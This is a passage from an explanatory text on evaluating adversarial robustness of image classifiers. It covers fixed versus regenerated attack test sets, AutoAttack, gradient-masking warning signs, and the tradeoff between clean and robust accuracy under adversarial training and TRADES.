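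A fixed test set contains perturbations aimed at the old model, so the adversarially trained model's score on it measures resistance to a transfer attack by someone who has the old model and cannot see the new one. A test set regenerated against the new model measures resistance to an attacker who knows that model. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) advises researchers to assume that the attacker knows the model, citing Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography that a system should stay secure even if its design is public. It also points out that robustness to white-box attacks implies robustness to attackers who know less, but not the reverse.

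Accuracy on a fixed perturbed test set can rise sharply even without a defence. In Kurakin and colleagues' transfer experiment, images that all fooled one network fooled a copy trained from different random weights only 32% of the time. A developer who had simply retrained the first network from new random weights would have seen accuracy rise from 0% to 68%. To correct for this, the developer can train a second standard model from new random weights and score it on the same test set. Only the adversarially trained model's gain over that score is evidence for adversarial training.

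### Four error rates from one pair of models

Goodfellow and colleagues compared a standard maxout network with an adversarially trained one on MNIST. They tested each network on FGSM examples (ε = 0.25) generated from its own gradients and from the other's.

| Source of the gradients | Error of the standard model | Error of the adversarially trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 89.4% | 19.6% |
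| Adversarially trained model | 40.9% | 17.9% |

Adversarial training lowers the error rate by 69.8 percentage points on a fixed test set made with the standard model (first row). On a regenerated test set, the error rate falls from 89.4% to 17.9%, a reduction of 71.5 points. On a fixed test set made with the adversarially trained model (second row), the reduction is only 23.0 points. So the same two networks, attack and budget can give a gain of 23 points or about 70, depending on which network's gradients the developer uses to make the test set.

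In the second column, the adversarially trained network made fewer errors on perturbations computed from its own gradients (17.9%) than on perturbations from the standard network (19.6%). This is a warning sign, because a white-box attacker can do anything a transfer attacker can, including training a standard model and reusing its perturbations. The best white-box attack must therefore cause at least as many errors as the transfer attack, and a white-box attack that causes fewer has missed harmful perturbations within the budget.

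The gap is about 170 of the 10,000 test images, which is probably too many to be chance. An attacker who tried both perturbations on each image would cause an error rate of at least 19.6%, and up to 37.5% if the two attacks fooled entirely different images. The label leaking that Kurakin and colleagues later found in this network may explain part of the gap. The curvature of the network's loss may also make FGSM a poor attack on it. Either way, the 17.9% understates the network's vulnerability, and a stronger attack would be needed to measure by how much.

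### One network under nine attacks

Mądry and colleagues tested their wide CIFAR-10 network with several attacks, all at ε = 8 on the 0–255 scale. They computed the perturbations on the network itself, on a second network adversarially trained in the same way, and on a copy trained only on clean images. The attack labelled CW uses PGD to increase a loss from Carlini and Wagner, the highest wrong-class score minus the correct-class score.

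| Source of the gradients | Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| – | None (clean images) | 87.3% |
| Standard copy | PGD, 7 steps | 86.0% |
| Standard copy | FGSM | 85.6% |
| Adversarially trained copy | CW, 30 steps | 78.7% |
| Adversarially trained copy | FGSM | 67.0% |
| Adversarially trained copy | PGD, 7 steps | 64.2% |
| The network itself | FGSM | 56.1% |
| The network itself | PGD, 7 steps | 50.0% |
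| The network itself | CW, 30 steps | 46.8% |
| The network itself | PGD, 20 steps | 45.8% |

The network loses 41.5 points of accuracy under 20 steps of PGD on its own gradients, but only 1.3 points on a fixed test set made with the standard copy. Judged by the fixed set alone, it would look almost completely robust. Transfer from the adversarially trained copy lowers accuracy much more than transfer from the standard copy, probably because networks trained in the same way have more similar gradients. The result of a transfer test therefore depends heavily on which model the attacker is assumed to have.

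Mądry and colleagues trained with the seven-step attack. Testing with that attack alone would have overstated accuracy at 50.0%, 4.2 points above the result with the 20-step attack. On MNIST, going from 40 steps to 100 lowered accuracy by 1.4 points, and going from one run to 20 restarts lowered it by 2.8.

These results have held up well. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) attacked the CIFAR-10 defence with up to 10,000 iterations and listed its accuracy as 47%. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) used AutoAttack to lower the released network's accuracy to 44.0%, three points below the 47.0% they give as the earlier figure.

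A weak test attack can also reverse the ranking of two defences. In *Bridging the Performance Gap between FGSM and PGD Adversarial Training*, Huang, Menkovski and colleagues (2020) trained one CIFAR-10 network on FGSM examples and another on PGD examples. The FGSM-trained network classified FGSM images much more accurately than clean ones, so a test set of FGSM images generated against it would have made it look highly robust. Under 20-step PGD with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, its accuracy was 9.1%, compared with 44.4% for the PGD-trained network.

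Huang and colleagues also measured how large a perturbation must be to change the model's prediction, using attacks that search for the smallest one. For each image, they divided the ℓ2 length of the perturbation by that of the image, then averaged the results. With the DeepFool attack, the average was 0.178 for the PGD-trained network and 0.022 for the FGSM-trained one. This measure does not depend on a chosen budget, but a weak attack inflates it too, by finding perturbations larger than necessary.

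### AutoAttack and RobustBench

PGD leaves the evaluator to choose a step size, a number of steps and a loss, and bad choices make a defence look better than it is. Croce and Hein built AutoAttack to remove these choices. It runs four attacks with fixed settings:

1. APGD-CE is a version of PGD that raises the cross-entropy loss and adjusts its own step size.
2. Targeted APGD-DLR uses the same procedure with a different loss, and tries in turn to push the input towards each of the nine wrong classes with the highest scores.
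3. Targeted FAB searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the answer, instead of for the highest loss within the budget.
4. Square Attack makes random changes and keeps those that help. It uses only the model's output scores, up to 5,000 times per image, and no gradients.

APGD runs for 100 steps. It starts with a step size of 2ε, large enough to cross the whole permitted range, so that it explores widely before searching more finely. It checks its progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70 and so on. If fewer than three-quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving at an unchanged step size, it halves the step size and returns to the best point found so far.

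The second loss addresses a weakness of cross-entropy. Suppose a two-class model gives the correct class a raw score of 5 and the wrong class a score of 0. The wrong class then has a probability of 0.7%, and the loss has a usable gradient. Multiplying both scores by 40 changes none of the model's answers, but the probability of the wrong class falls to about 10⁻⁸⁷, which ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. The gradient becomes zero as well, and PGD has no direction to follow. Croce and Hein's *difference of logits ratio* is

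$$\text{DLR} = \frac{w - c}{h_1 - h_3},$$

where $c$ is the raw score of the correct class, $w$ is the highest score of any wrong class, and $h_1$ and $h_3$ are the highest and third highest scores overall. For scores of 5, 3 and 1 with the first class correct, the value is −2/4 = −0.5. Multiplying all three by 40 gives −80/160, which is still −0.5. (The targeted version slightly changes the fraction.)

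The choice of attack made a large difference to the measured robustness of a 2019 defence by Atzmon and colleagues. The model classified 81.3% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly. Its accuracy was 79.7% under APGD-CE but 41.2% under the targeted DLR attack.

AutoAttack runs four attacks and counts an input as robust only if all four fail on it. Different attacks can succeed on different inputs, so the combined accuracy can be lower than the accuracy under any single attack. For a 2020 defence by Xiao and colleagues, accuracy was 40.0% under APGD-CE, 32.3% under the DLR attack, 79.3% under FAB (the same as on clean images) and 20.4% under Square Attack. The combined accuracy was 18.5%, while the original paper had claimed 52.4%.

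Croce and Hein applied AutoAttack to 49 non-randomised models from recent papers. For 48 of them, robust accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported, by more than 10 points in 13 cases and more than 30 points in eight. Models trained with PGD or close variants of it mostly lost only a few points. The CIFAR-10 network that Wong and colleagues trained quickly with FGSM fell from 46.1% to 43.2% robust accuracy, nearly the same as Mądry and colleagues' network, so its robustness was mostly real.

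On all nine MNIST models, Square Attack lowered accuracy at least as much as any of the gradient-based attacks. It reduced the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' network to 88.6%, compared with 90.6% for both versions of APGD. This is the same warning sign as in Goodfellow and colleagues' results, since an attack that ignores gradients should not beat attacks that use them. A plausible cause is the thresholds in the network's first layer, which return zero for dark pixels, so their gradient there is also zero. The difference is small, and the network remains robust on the combined measure.

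*RobustBench* (2020) provides a library of more than 80 robust models and a public ranking of defences based on AutoAttack. Its maintainers invite outside researchers to submit stronger attacks, especially where AutoAttack flags that its own estimate of robustness may be too high. AutoAttack is still the standard tool, according to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026).

*Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that AutoAttack is too strong to be informative. At ε = 8/255, the paper says, it alters images so much that even simple detectors catch almost all of them, so such attacks would rarely succeed in practice. This is a fair criticism of AutoAttack as a model of real attackers, but it does not show that the measured robust accuracy is wrong. A classifier with a detector is a different system, and a fair test of it would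 let the attacker try to evade the detector too. The paper also found that AutoAttack becomes less effective as image resolution increases. This is a more direct problem, because measured robust accuracy on large images could then be too high.

*Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a comparison of image classifiers, mainly used FGSM and PGD rather than AutoAttack, because AutoAttack reduced nearly all models without adversarial training to below 10% accuracy, where it can hardly distinguish them. A smaller perturbation budget would be another way to separate these models, without requiring a weaker attack. In two training set-ups, robustness improved under FGSM and PGD but not under AutoAttack, though the differences were not statistically significant.

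There is also evidence that AutoAttack is too weak. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a preprint that reviews evaluation methods, cites an attack called Margin Decomposition that did more damage than AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models. Croce and Hein themselves recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences and do not claim that it finds the worst perturbation. Developers can also tune their defences to a standard test, perhaps without meaning to.

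### Adaptive attacks and warning signs

An *adaptive attack* is one that an evaluator designs for a particular defence, using full knowledge of how that defence works. Carlini and colleagues consider adaptive attacks the most important part of an evaluation. Existing attacks and their default settings worked against earlier defences, but they may fail against a new one for reasons unrelated to its robustness. The evaluator therefore has to work out why an attack might fail and change it accordingly.

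Athalye and colleagues studied nine defences accepted in 2018 by ICLR, a leading conference, and found that seven relied on *obfuscated gradients*, a kind of gradient masking caused by the defence's design. Some of these defences cleaned the image with an operation that has no useful gradient. Cleaning changes an image only slightly, so the researchers ran the operation as usual but ignored it when computing gradients for their attacks. Other defences altered the image at random, so the researchers averaged the gradient over many random draws. They defeated six of the seven defences completely and the other partly.

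The remaining two defences, Mądry and colleagues' method and cascade adversarial training, were both forms of adversarial training. Cascade adversarial training resembles the use of stored perturbed copies. Its developers trained one model, attacked it with an iterative method, added the resulting examples to the training data, and trained a second model on these together with fresh one-step examples. Athalye and colleagues reduced its accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 15% at ε = 0.015. Mądry and colleagues' network kept 47% accuracy at twice that budget. This is weak evidence against stored copies, because the second model's one-step training may have caused the low accuracy.

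Plain adversarial training adds no cleaning operation or randomness, so ordinary gradient attacks apply to it directly. It can still learn to mask its gradients. Athalye and colleagues list five patterns that should hold in any sound evaluation, and a violation of any of them suggests that the attack is failing:

1. Iterative attacks do at least as much harm as one-step attacks.
2. White-box attacks do at least as much harm as black-box attacks.
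3. An attack with an unlimited budget succeeds on every input.
4. Random sampling within the budget, with 100,000 points or more, finds no errors on inputs where gradient attacks find none.
5. A larger budget gives a higher success rate.

Running an attack for more steps cannot raise accuracy on the perturbed test set if the attack keeps the most damaging point it has found for each example. Some versions of PGD return only the last point, which may be less damaging than an earlier one, so accuracy can rise slightly with more steps. If it does, the evaluator should keep the most damaging point and run the attack until accuracy stops falling.

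The third pattern follows from an unlimited budget, ε = 1 on the 0–1 scale, which lets the attacker replace any image with any other, including one that the model assigns to a different class. Accuracy must therefore fall to 0% if the attack works, unless the model gives every input the same label, since no perturbation can then change its output. On ten equally common classes, such a model scores 10% on clean images and under every attack.

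FGSM on a model with masked gradients can violate the fifth pattern. In the earlier single-pixel example, changing the pixel by $t$ adds $10t - 5000t^3$ to the score. For a positive image with a clean score of +0.1, FGSM at ε = 0.02 lowers the pixel and the score falls to −0.06, causing an error. At ε = 0.1, the score rises to +4.1 and the model answers correctly. The larger budget still permits the smaller change that causes the error, so the correct answer at ε = 0.1 is no evidence of robustness. This problem would show up in a plot of accuracy against ε but not in a single figure at ε = 0.1.

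Passing all five checks does not prove that an evaluation is sound. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) object that researchers had begun to treat the checks as sufficient, even though the checks miss some cases of obfuscation, particularly in defences that add random noise. Athalye and colleagues had also said the list might be incomplete.

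In a longer checklist, Carlini and colleagues also advise researchers not to rely on FGSM and not to test only with the attacks they used in training. They recommend verifying that each attack has converged and trying several kinds of attack, including some that don't use gradients. *Learning to Defend by Learning to Attack* (2018) applies this checklist to its own defence.

Random noise is a weak test partly because it misses rare failures. In an example from Carlini and colleagues, a system fails once in a billion random trials, so a million trials would have only a 0.1% chance of finding a failure.

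### Which test inputs to attack

Researchers also differ on which inputs belong in a perturbed test set. Some attack every test input, while others leave out those the model already misclassifies, since the attack has no correct prediction to change. Carlini and colleagues note that definitions of an adversarial example also vary on this point.

In a hypothetical test set of 1,000 images, the standard model classifies 950 correctly when clean and 500 under attack. The adversarially trained model classifies 870 correctly when clean and 700 under attack. The table shows how the choice of images changes the comparison. Its figures are based on the assumption that 680 of the adversarially trained model's 700 correct answers under attack are on images that the standard model gets right when clean, and that 270 are on the 450 images where the attack fools the standard model.

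| Images included | Standard model under attack | Adversarially trained model under attack | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 50.0% | 70.0% | 20.0 points |
| The 950 that the standard model gets right when clean | 52.6% | 71.6% | 18.9 points |
| For each model, those it gets right itself when clean | 52.6% | 80.5% | 27.8 points |
| The 450 where the attack fools the standard model | 0.0% | 60.0% | 60.0 points |

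Selecting only the images that the standard model gets right hardly changes the difference under attack in this example, but it distorts the comparison on clean images. The standard model has a clean accuracy of 100% on these images by construction. If the other model gets 850 of the 950 right, it appears to lose 10.5 points of clean accuracy, although the loss on the full test set is 8.0 points.

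The third choice is misleading in another way, because it ignores each model's own errors on clean images. A model's score could rise because it misclassified difficult images even before an attack. The fourth choice is the worst, because it guarantees that the standard model scores 0%. Almost any other model would do better on these images, including a standard model retrained from different random initial weights.

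Croce and Hein define adversarial examples only for correctly classified inputs, but they report robust accuracy over the whole test set (or 1,000 images for ImageNet). Inputs that the model misclassifies when clean count as errors without being attacked. This saves computation and gives the same robust accuracy as attacking every input, provided that the attack is allowed to leave an input unchanged.

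The precision of the measurement also depends on the number of images. With 1,000 images and a robust accuracy near 46%, the 95% margin of error is about three points in each direction, so a difference of one or two points between defences could easily be due to chance.

### Three applied studies

Many applied papers report large gains from adversarial training based on a few attacks. The table gives results from two of these papers. Galib and Bashyal adversarially trained their time-series models, including the recurrent network (an LSTM) that classified brain recordings. Chowdhury (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, tested convolutional networks on four image collections, including Fashion-MNIST, which contains small pictures of clothing.

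| Data and attack | Standard model, clean | Standard model, perturbed | Adversarially trained model, perturbed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain recordings, FGSM | 82.5% | 58.5% | 81.3% |
| Brain recordings, BIM | 82.5% | 72.8% | 82.5% |
| Brain recordings, PGD | 82.5% | 62.4% | 65.1% |
| CIFAR-10, FGSM | 78.2% | 49.3% | 71.2% |
| ImageNet, FGSM | 74.3% | 46.7% | 70.0% |
| MNIST, FGSM | 86.2% | 65.9% | 80.3% |
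| Fashion-MNIST, FGSM | 87.3% | 60.5% | 81.8% |

Galib and Bashyal say they tested the adversarially trained models on the "original perturbed testing data". This test set is fixed, so the gain of 22.7 points under FGSM measures resistance to perturbations aimed at the original model. They did not attack the new models directly. They also did not test a standard model retrained without adversarial training, so some of the gain might have come from retraining alone.

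The differences between attacks also suggest that the new models may have learned to recognise particular perturbations. Accuracy recovered almost completely under FGSM and BIM, which always produce the same perturbation for a given model and input. It rose by only 2.7 points under PGD, which starts at a random point. If Galib and Bashyal used the same standard model to make both the training and test perturbations, the new model could have learned the pattern in that model's perturbations. It is unclear whether they did, because they describe a combined training set of clean and perturbed data but also a min-max procedure.

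As noted earlier, FGSM harmed the standard model more than BIM and PGD did, which also fails the first of Athalye and colleagues' checks. Coarse attack settings may explain this, since BIM and PGD took steps of 0.1 to 0.2 within budgets of 0.1 to 0.3, hardly finer than a single FGSM step. Adversarial training also did not help in every case, as a simpler recurrent network's score on the BIM test set fell from 73% to 66% afterwards.

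Chowdhury regenerated the perturbed test set by applying FGSM again to each adversarially trained network. The gains of 14 to 23 points therefore show white-box resistance, but only to FGSM, the attack used in training, and they don't rule out label leaking or catastrophic overfitting. Andriushchenko and Flammarion's collapsed network scored even higher under FGSM, so Chowdhury's 71.2% on CIFAR-10 is compatible with no robustness at all. A single run of PGD with 20 or more steps would have been much more informative.

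The perturbation budgets in Chowdhury's paper are also inconsistent. One table gives the standard networks' perturbed accuracies at ε = 0.1. Another gives the same figures for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet at ε = 0.03, next to the results for the adversarially trained networks. If the standard networks were tested at 0.1 and the adversarially trained ones at 0.03, part of the gain comes from the easier test. Neither Chowdhury nor Galib and Bashyal report the adversarially trained models' accuracy on clean data.

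Pham, Ho and Doan (2025) tested more attacks in *Regularized Adversarial Training for Robust CNN Image Classification*, and their results show why this is useful. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet50 network trained with both adversarial training and a penalty on large weights had 87.8% accuracy on clean images and 87.5% under PGD. The paper's abstract describes such results as reducing the accuracy drop to zero. But the same network scored 18.4% under FGSM and 0.0% under both BIM and the Carlini–Wagner attack, so its worst-case accuracy was zero.

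PGD and BIM are nearly the same attack, so a sound version of PGD should not leave accuracy at 87.5% where BIM reduces it to 0.0%. One of the paper's formulas may explain the difference. It defines PGD training examples by a single step of 2/255, which is less than a tenth of the budget of 0.1. If the test attack used the same formula, it barely changed the images. All the accuracies for this method are multiples of 1/320, to within rounding, which suggests that Pham and colleagues tested on 320 images rather than the full test set of 10,000.

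Another of their methods penalised large gradients. With it, five of the six CIFAR-10 networks scored 9.38% both on clean images and under all four attacks, so their accuracy drop was zero. These networks probably gave every image the same label. If so, their labels cannot distinguish perturbed images from clean ones, though Pham and colleagues suggest that the method could help to detect attacks.

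## What adversarial training does to clean accuracy

A clean test set shows how much the defence lowers accuracy on unattacked inputs. Most deployed classifiers handle far more ordinary inputs than attacks, so even a modest loss matters. If clean accuracy falls from 95% to 87%, the classifier makes 80,000 more errors per million unattacked images. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) warn in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* that a designer facing such a loss might give up on robustness altogether.

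### How much clean accuracy falls

The effect of adversarial training on clean accuracy ranges from a gain to a loss of more than 12 percentage points. The table below includes results from Goodfellow and colleagues, Kurakin and colleagues, and Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), who trained networks with PGD at several budgets in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*. The last row comes from *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020). All budgets are ℓ∞ on the 0–1 pixel scale.

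| Study and data | Training attack | Budget | Clean accuracy, standard | Clean accuracy, adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goodfellow, MNIST | FGSM | 0.25 | 99.06% | 99.16% |
| Goodfellow, MNIST, larger network | FGSM | 0.25 | 98.86% | 99.22% |
| Kurakin, ImageNet | One step, least likely label | up to 16/255 | 78.4% | 77.6% |
| Kurakin, ImageNet, deeper network | One step, least likely label | up to 16/255 | 78.7% | 78.1% |
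| Tsipras, MNIST | PGD | 0.1 | 99.31% | 99.36% |
| Tsipras, MNIST | PGD | 0.3 | 99.31% | 97.37% |
| Tsipras, CIFAR-10 | PGD | 2/255 | 92.2% | 89.6% |
| Tsipras, CIFAR-10 | PGD | 4/255 | 92.2% | 86.5% |
| Tsipras, CIFAR-10 | PGD | 8/255 | 92.2% | 79.6% |
| Raghunathan, CIFAR-10, wide network | PGD | 8/255 | 95.2% | 87.3% |

Goodfellow and colleagues' first improvement, from 0.94% to 0.84% error, is a difference of ten images in a test set of 10,000 and could be chance. The larger network's improvement is less likely to be chance. That network overfitted slightly and made 114 errors with standard training, but averaged about 78 over five runs with adversarial training.

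Kurakin and colleagues suggest that adversarial training acts as a regulariser, which keeps a model from fitting its training data too closely. This helps when labelled data are scarce and overfitting causes most of the errors. On ImageNet, networks already make many errors on the training images, so further regularisation can lower clean accuracy.

Another reason clean accuracy fell only slightly on ImageNet is that the training attack was weak. Training on it left the network with almost no resistance to iterative attacks. When Kurakin and colleagues trained on iterative attacks instead, clean accuracy fell significantly and the network still did not become robust.

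In Tsipras and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, adversarial training reduced clean accuracy more as the perturbation budget grew, from 2.6 percentage points at 2/255 to 12.6 at 8/255. Filling half of every batch with clean images shrank the drop at 8/255 to 7.5 points, but lowered robust accuracy from 41.9% to 37.6%. Ye and colleagues' 2025 CIFAR-10 network, trained with every image perturbed, still classified only 78.7% of clean images correctly.

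The loss of clean accuracy also depends on the data. Gulshad and Smeulders (2021), in *Natural Perturbed Training for General Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers*, trained networks on clean and PGD-perturbed images from six datasets. They tuned the perturbation budget for each dataset so that an attack lowered a standard network's accuracy by ten points. Adversarial training lowered clean accuracy on five datasets but not on STL-10, which has only 5,000 training images in ten classes. Clean accuracy fell on a dataset of bird photographs with 5,395 training images, so a small training set doesn't explain the STL-10 result by itself. The bird photographs cover 200 species, and telling similar species apart may depend on fine details that an attack can erase.

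### One reliable feature and many weak ones

Tsipras and colleagues argue that the conflict can lie in the data, in which case no training method could remove it. In an earlier example, a model could rely on one strong cue and ignore 400 weak ones without losing any accuracy, because the strong cue was always right. Tsipras and colleagues make the strong cue fallible. The label $y$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and each input has $d + 1$ features:

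$$x_1 = \begin{cases} +y & \text{with probability } p \\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p \end{cases} \qquad x_2, \dots, x_{d+1} \sim \mathcal{N}(\eta y, 1).$$

The first feature equals the label with probability $p$, say 0.95. Every other feature is a noisy number whose average is shifted towards the label by a small amount η.

With $d$ = 10,000 weak features and η = 0.03, the sign of one weak feature matches the label only 51.2% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 has a mean of 0.03 in the direction of the label and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign is right 99.87% of the time. A classifier that uses this average is much more accurate than one that uses the strong feature.

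Suppose an attacker can change every feature by up to ε = 0.06, which is 2η. The attacker shifts each weak feature against the label, so their average has a mean of 0.03 in the wrong direction. The accuracy of the classifier that uses this average falls to 0.13%. The strong feature is always +1 or −1, and a change of 0.06 cannot reverse its sign, so a classifier that uses it alone scores 95% with or without the attack.

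A classifier that combines the features cleverly cannot escape the conflict. Tsipras and colleagues proved that if clean accuracy is at least 1 − δ, then for any ε of at least 2η

$$\text{robust accuracy} \;\le\; \frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta.$$

For $p$ = 0.95, robust accuracy is at most 19δ. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can therefore have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% can have at most 76%. At 95% clean accuracy the bound is 95%, and a classifier that uses only the strong feature reaches it.

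This happens because some attacked inputs look exactly like rare clean ones. After the attack on an input labelled +1, the weak features have the distribution normal for −1, while the strong feature is still usually +1. In clean data, the same combination occurs when the label is −1 and the strong feature is wrong. The classifier can't distinguish these two cases, so it has to rely on either the strong feature or the weak ones.

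The strong and weak features conflict on 5% of clean inputs, and on those inputs the weak features are right. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can be wrong on at most a fifth of these conflicts, so it follows the strong feature in at most a fifth of them. Under attack, the features conflict on 95% of inputs, and the strong feature is right. The classifier is therefore correct on at most a fifth of that 95%, or 19% of all inputs.

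Tsipras and colleagues also proved that when η is at least 4/√d, standard training on such data gives a linear support vector machine over 99% clean accuracy but under 1% robust accuracy. Under the same condition, adversarial training gives this kind of classifier an accuracy of $p$ on both. These results concern the whole distribution, so collecting more data would not remove the conflict between clean and robust accuracy.

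### Whether the argument applies to images

The bound depends on two conditions. First, the strong feature must sometimes be wrong, because with $p$ = 1 a classifier could use it alone and be perfect on both measures. Second, the budget must be large enough to reverse the weak features. At ε = 0.01 in the example above, the average of the weak features would still be right 97.7% of the time under attack, making it more accurate than the strong feature.

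Yang and colleagues argue that real images do not meet such conditions. They prove that a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists if inputs from different classes are always at least 2$r$ apart. This classifier assigns each input to the nearest class. An input perturbed by less than $r$ is still within $r$ of its own class and more than $r$ from every other class, so it is still classified correctly.

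To see whether images of different classes are far enough apart, they measured the smallest ℓ∞ distance between such images in the training set. On CIFAR-10 it was 0.212, and the perturbation budget of 0.031 requires only twice that budget, or 0.062. The distance was 0.737 on MNIST, with a budget of 0.1, and 0.094 on SVHN, with a budget of 0.031, after they removed three duplicate or noisy images. On Restricted ImageNet, which groups some ImageNet classes into broad ones such as "dog" and "bird", it was 0.180, with a budget of 0.005.

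This measurement is weaker evidence than it looks, because data from Tsipras and colleagues' distribution would pass the same test. With 10,000 noisy features, two inputs almost always differ by a large amount in at least one of them. In a sample of 60,000 inputs, the closest pair with opposite labels would be more than 4 apart, while a perturbation budget of 0.06 requires a separation of only 0.12. The bound still holds for that distribution. A classifier could be perfectly robust on the sample, but that robustness would not carry over to new inputs.

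Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they measured a finite set of images, not the distribution it came from. They also object that the bound needs a budget of at least 2η, while the usual budgets are much smaller than the distance between images. But η is the strength of one weak feature, and it can be tiny even when images are far apart. At the usual budgets, their standard networks scored under 8% on attacked images from CIFAR-10, SVHN and Restricted ImageNet, which suggests that attackers can reverse many of the features those networks use. On MNIST, two standard networks still scored 60% and 86%.

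Raghunathan and colleagues make the simpler objection that people recognise images accurately and barely notice such perturbations, so an accurate and robust classifier exists. Tsipras and colleagues had already replied that people are less accurate than machine-learning models on some benchmarks, perhaps because the models use brittle features that people ignore. They added that even if a perfect classifier exists, current models may owe part of their accuracy to these features and will lose that part when adversarial training removes them.

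Training may also fail to find a robust classifier even when one exists. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) describes a family of data distributions, each of which has a perfectly robust classifier. A simple algorithm learns a perfectly accurate classifier for any of them, but the paper argues that learning a robust one takes more data.

### Limited data as a cause

Yang and colleagues' training results suggest that much of the loss of clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 comes from poor generalisation. Their PGD-trained network classified 99.8% of clean training images correctly but only 83.5% of clean test images, whereas a standard network scored 100% and 93.8%. The PGD-trained network's gap between training and test accuracy was wider under attack, with about 93% on the training images and 43.5% on the test images.

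They then added dropout, which switches off random units during training to reduce overfitting. Dropout raised the PGD-trained network's clean accuracy from 83.5% to 85.2% on CIFAR-10 and from 91.7% to 93.1% on SVHN. The gains support their explanation, but most of the loss on CIFAR-10 remained.

Raghunathan and colleagues show how extra, correctly labelled data can raise clean error even when one model fits all the data perfectly. Suppose a linear model has two parameters with true values 1 and 0, and the ordinary training data contain no information about either. A common rule picks the smallest parameters that fit the data, which here are (0, 0). If one correctly labelled point with inputs (1, 1) and target 1 is added, the rule picks (0.5, 0.5), which moves the first parameter closer to its true value and the second further away.

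Whether this helps depends on how much each input varies in ordinary data. If the first input has a mean square of 1 and the second 10, and they are uncorrelated, the average squared error rises from 1 to 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 10 = 2.75. A second extra point with inputs (1, 0) would determine both parameters and bring the error to zero. In this account, the harm comes from having too little data to determine every parameter, and it disappears once there is enough.

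Raghunathan and colleagues found that PGD training on CIFAR-10 reduced clean accuracy less as the labelled training set grew. Tsipras and colleagues, by contrast, had found that adversarial training raised clean accuracy when there were few training images, especially on MNIST, and lowered it only when the training set was large. The two findings may describe different parts of one curve. Raghunathan and colleagues cite a theoretical analysis by Min and colleagues (2020) in which, for small perturbations, the loss of clean accuracy first grows with the amount of data and then falls to zero.

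If adversarial training lowers clean accuracy because data are limited, extra unlabelled images should help. *Robust self-training* trains a standard model on the labelled data, uses it to label the extra images, and then trains a second model adversarially on both sets. *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (2019) reports that this method mostly removed the drop in clean performance in a small curve-fitting problem. Raghunathan and colleagues proved that in linear regression without noise, and with unlimited unlabelled data, the method never does worse on clean data than the standard model.

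They also tested it on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, with 500,000 extra images. The clean accuracy of PGD training rose from 87.3% to 91.8%, and its accuracy under a 20-step attack rose from 45.8% to 58.5%. A standard model given the same extra images also improved, from 95.2% to 96.4%, so the gap in clean accuracy between the two shrank from 7.9 points to 4.6. It is unclear whether more data would close the rest of the gap.

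### Setting the balance with TRADES

PGD training gives the developer no direct control over the balance between clean and robust accuracy except through the budget. TRADES, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2019, adds a weight for this purpose. Its loss is

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[ L(\theta, x, y) + \beta \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon} \mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(x)\,\Vert\,p_\theta(x+\delta)\big)\Big].$$

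Here $p_\theta(x)$ is the model's list of class probabilities for $x$. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL measures how much two such lists differ, and is zero when they are equal. The first term rewards correct answers on clean inputs. The second penalises any change in the model's output under attack, whether or not the original output was correct.

The weight β controls how much clean accuracy the model gives up for stability. Suppose, on a two-class problem, model A gives the correct label a probability of 0.95 on the clean input and 0.80 under attack, while model B gives it 0.85 and 0.83. The clean loss is 0.051 for A and 0.163 for B, and the divergence is 0.094 for A and 0.001 for B. With β = 1, the total losses are 0.145 for A and 0.164 for B, so training favors A. With β = 6, they are 0.615 and 0.171, so training favors B.

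At β = 0, TRADES becomes standard training. At very high β, the second term dominates the loss, and a model can minimize it by giving every input the same output, which ruins clean accuracy.

Bond and Lingg (2022), in *Robustness Evaluation and Adversarial Training of an Instance Segmentation Model*, used a version of TRADES on a network that marks lane lines on roads. Their algorithm starts each attack from slightly noisy pixels because the divergence is at its minimum of zero at the clean input, so its gradient there is also zero. They cite a recommended range of 1 to 10 for the weight β in classification. Their network outputs probabilities for 57,600 positions in each image instead of one set per image, so they divided this range by 57,600 and chose a weight of 0.00002. A suitable β therefore depends on the form of the network's output.

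Yang and colleagues trained networks with three values of β and tested them with ten-step PGD. The perturbation budget was 0.031 for CIFAR-10 and 0.005 for Restricted ImageNet.

| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, attacked | Restricted ImageNet, clean | Restricted ImageNet, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 93.8% | 0.0% | 93.5% | 7.9% |
| PGD | 83.5% | 43.5% | 90.3% | 82.3% |
| TRADES, β = 1 | 85.0% | 43.7% | 92.3% | 79.9% |
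| TRADES, β = 3 | 85.6% | 46.6% | 90.8% | 82.3% |
| TRADES, β = 6 | 84.5% | 48.6% | 88.9% | 82.1% |

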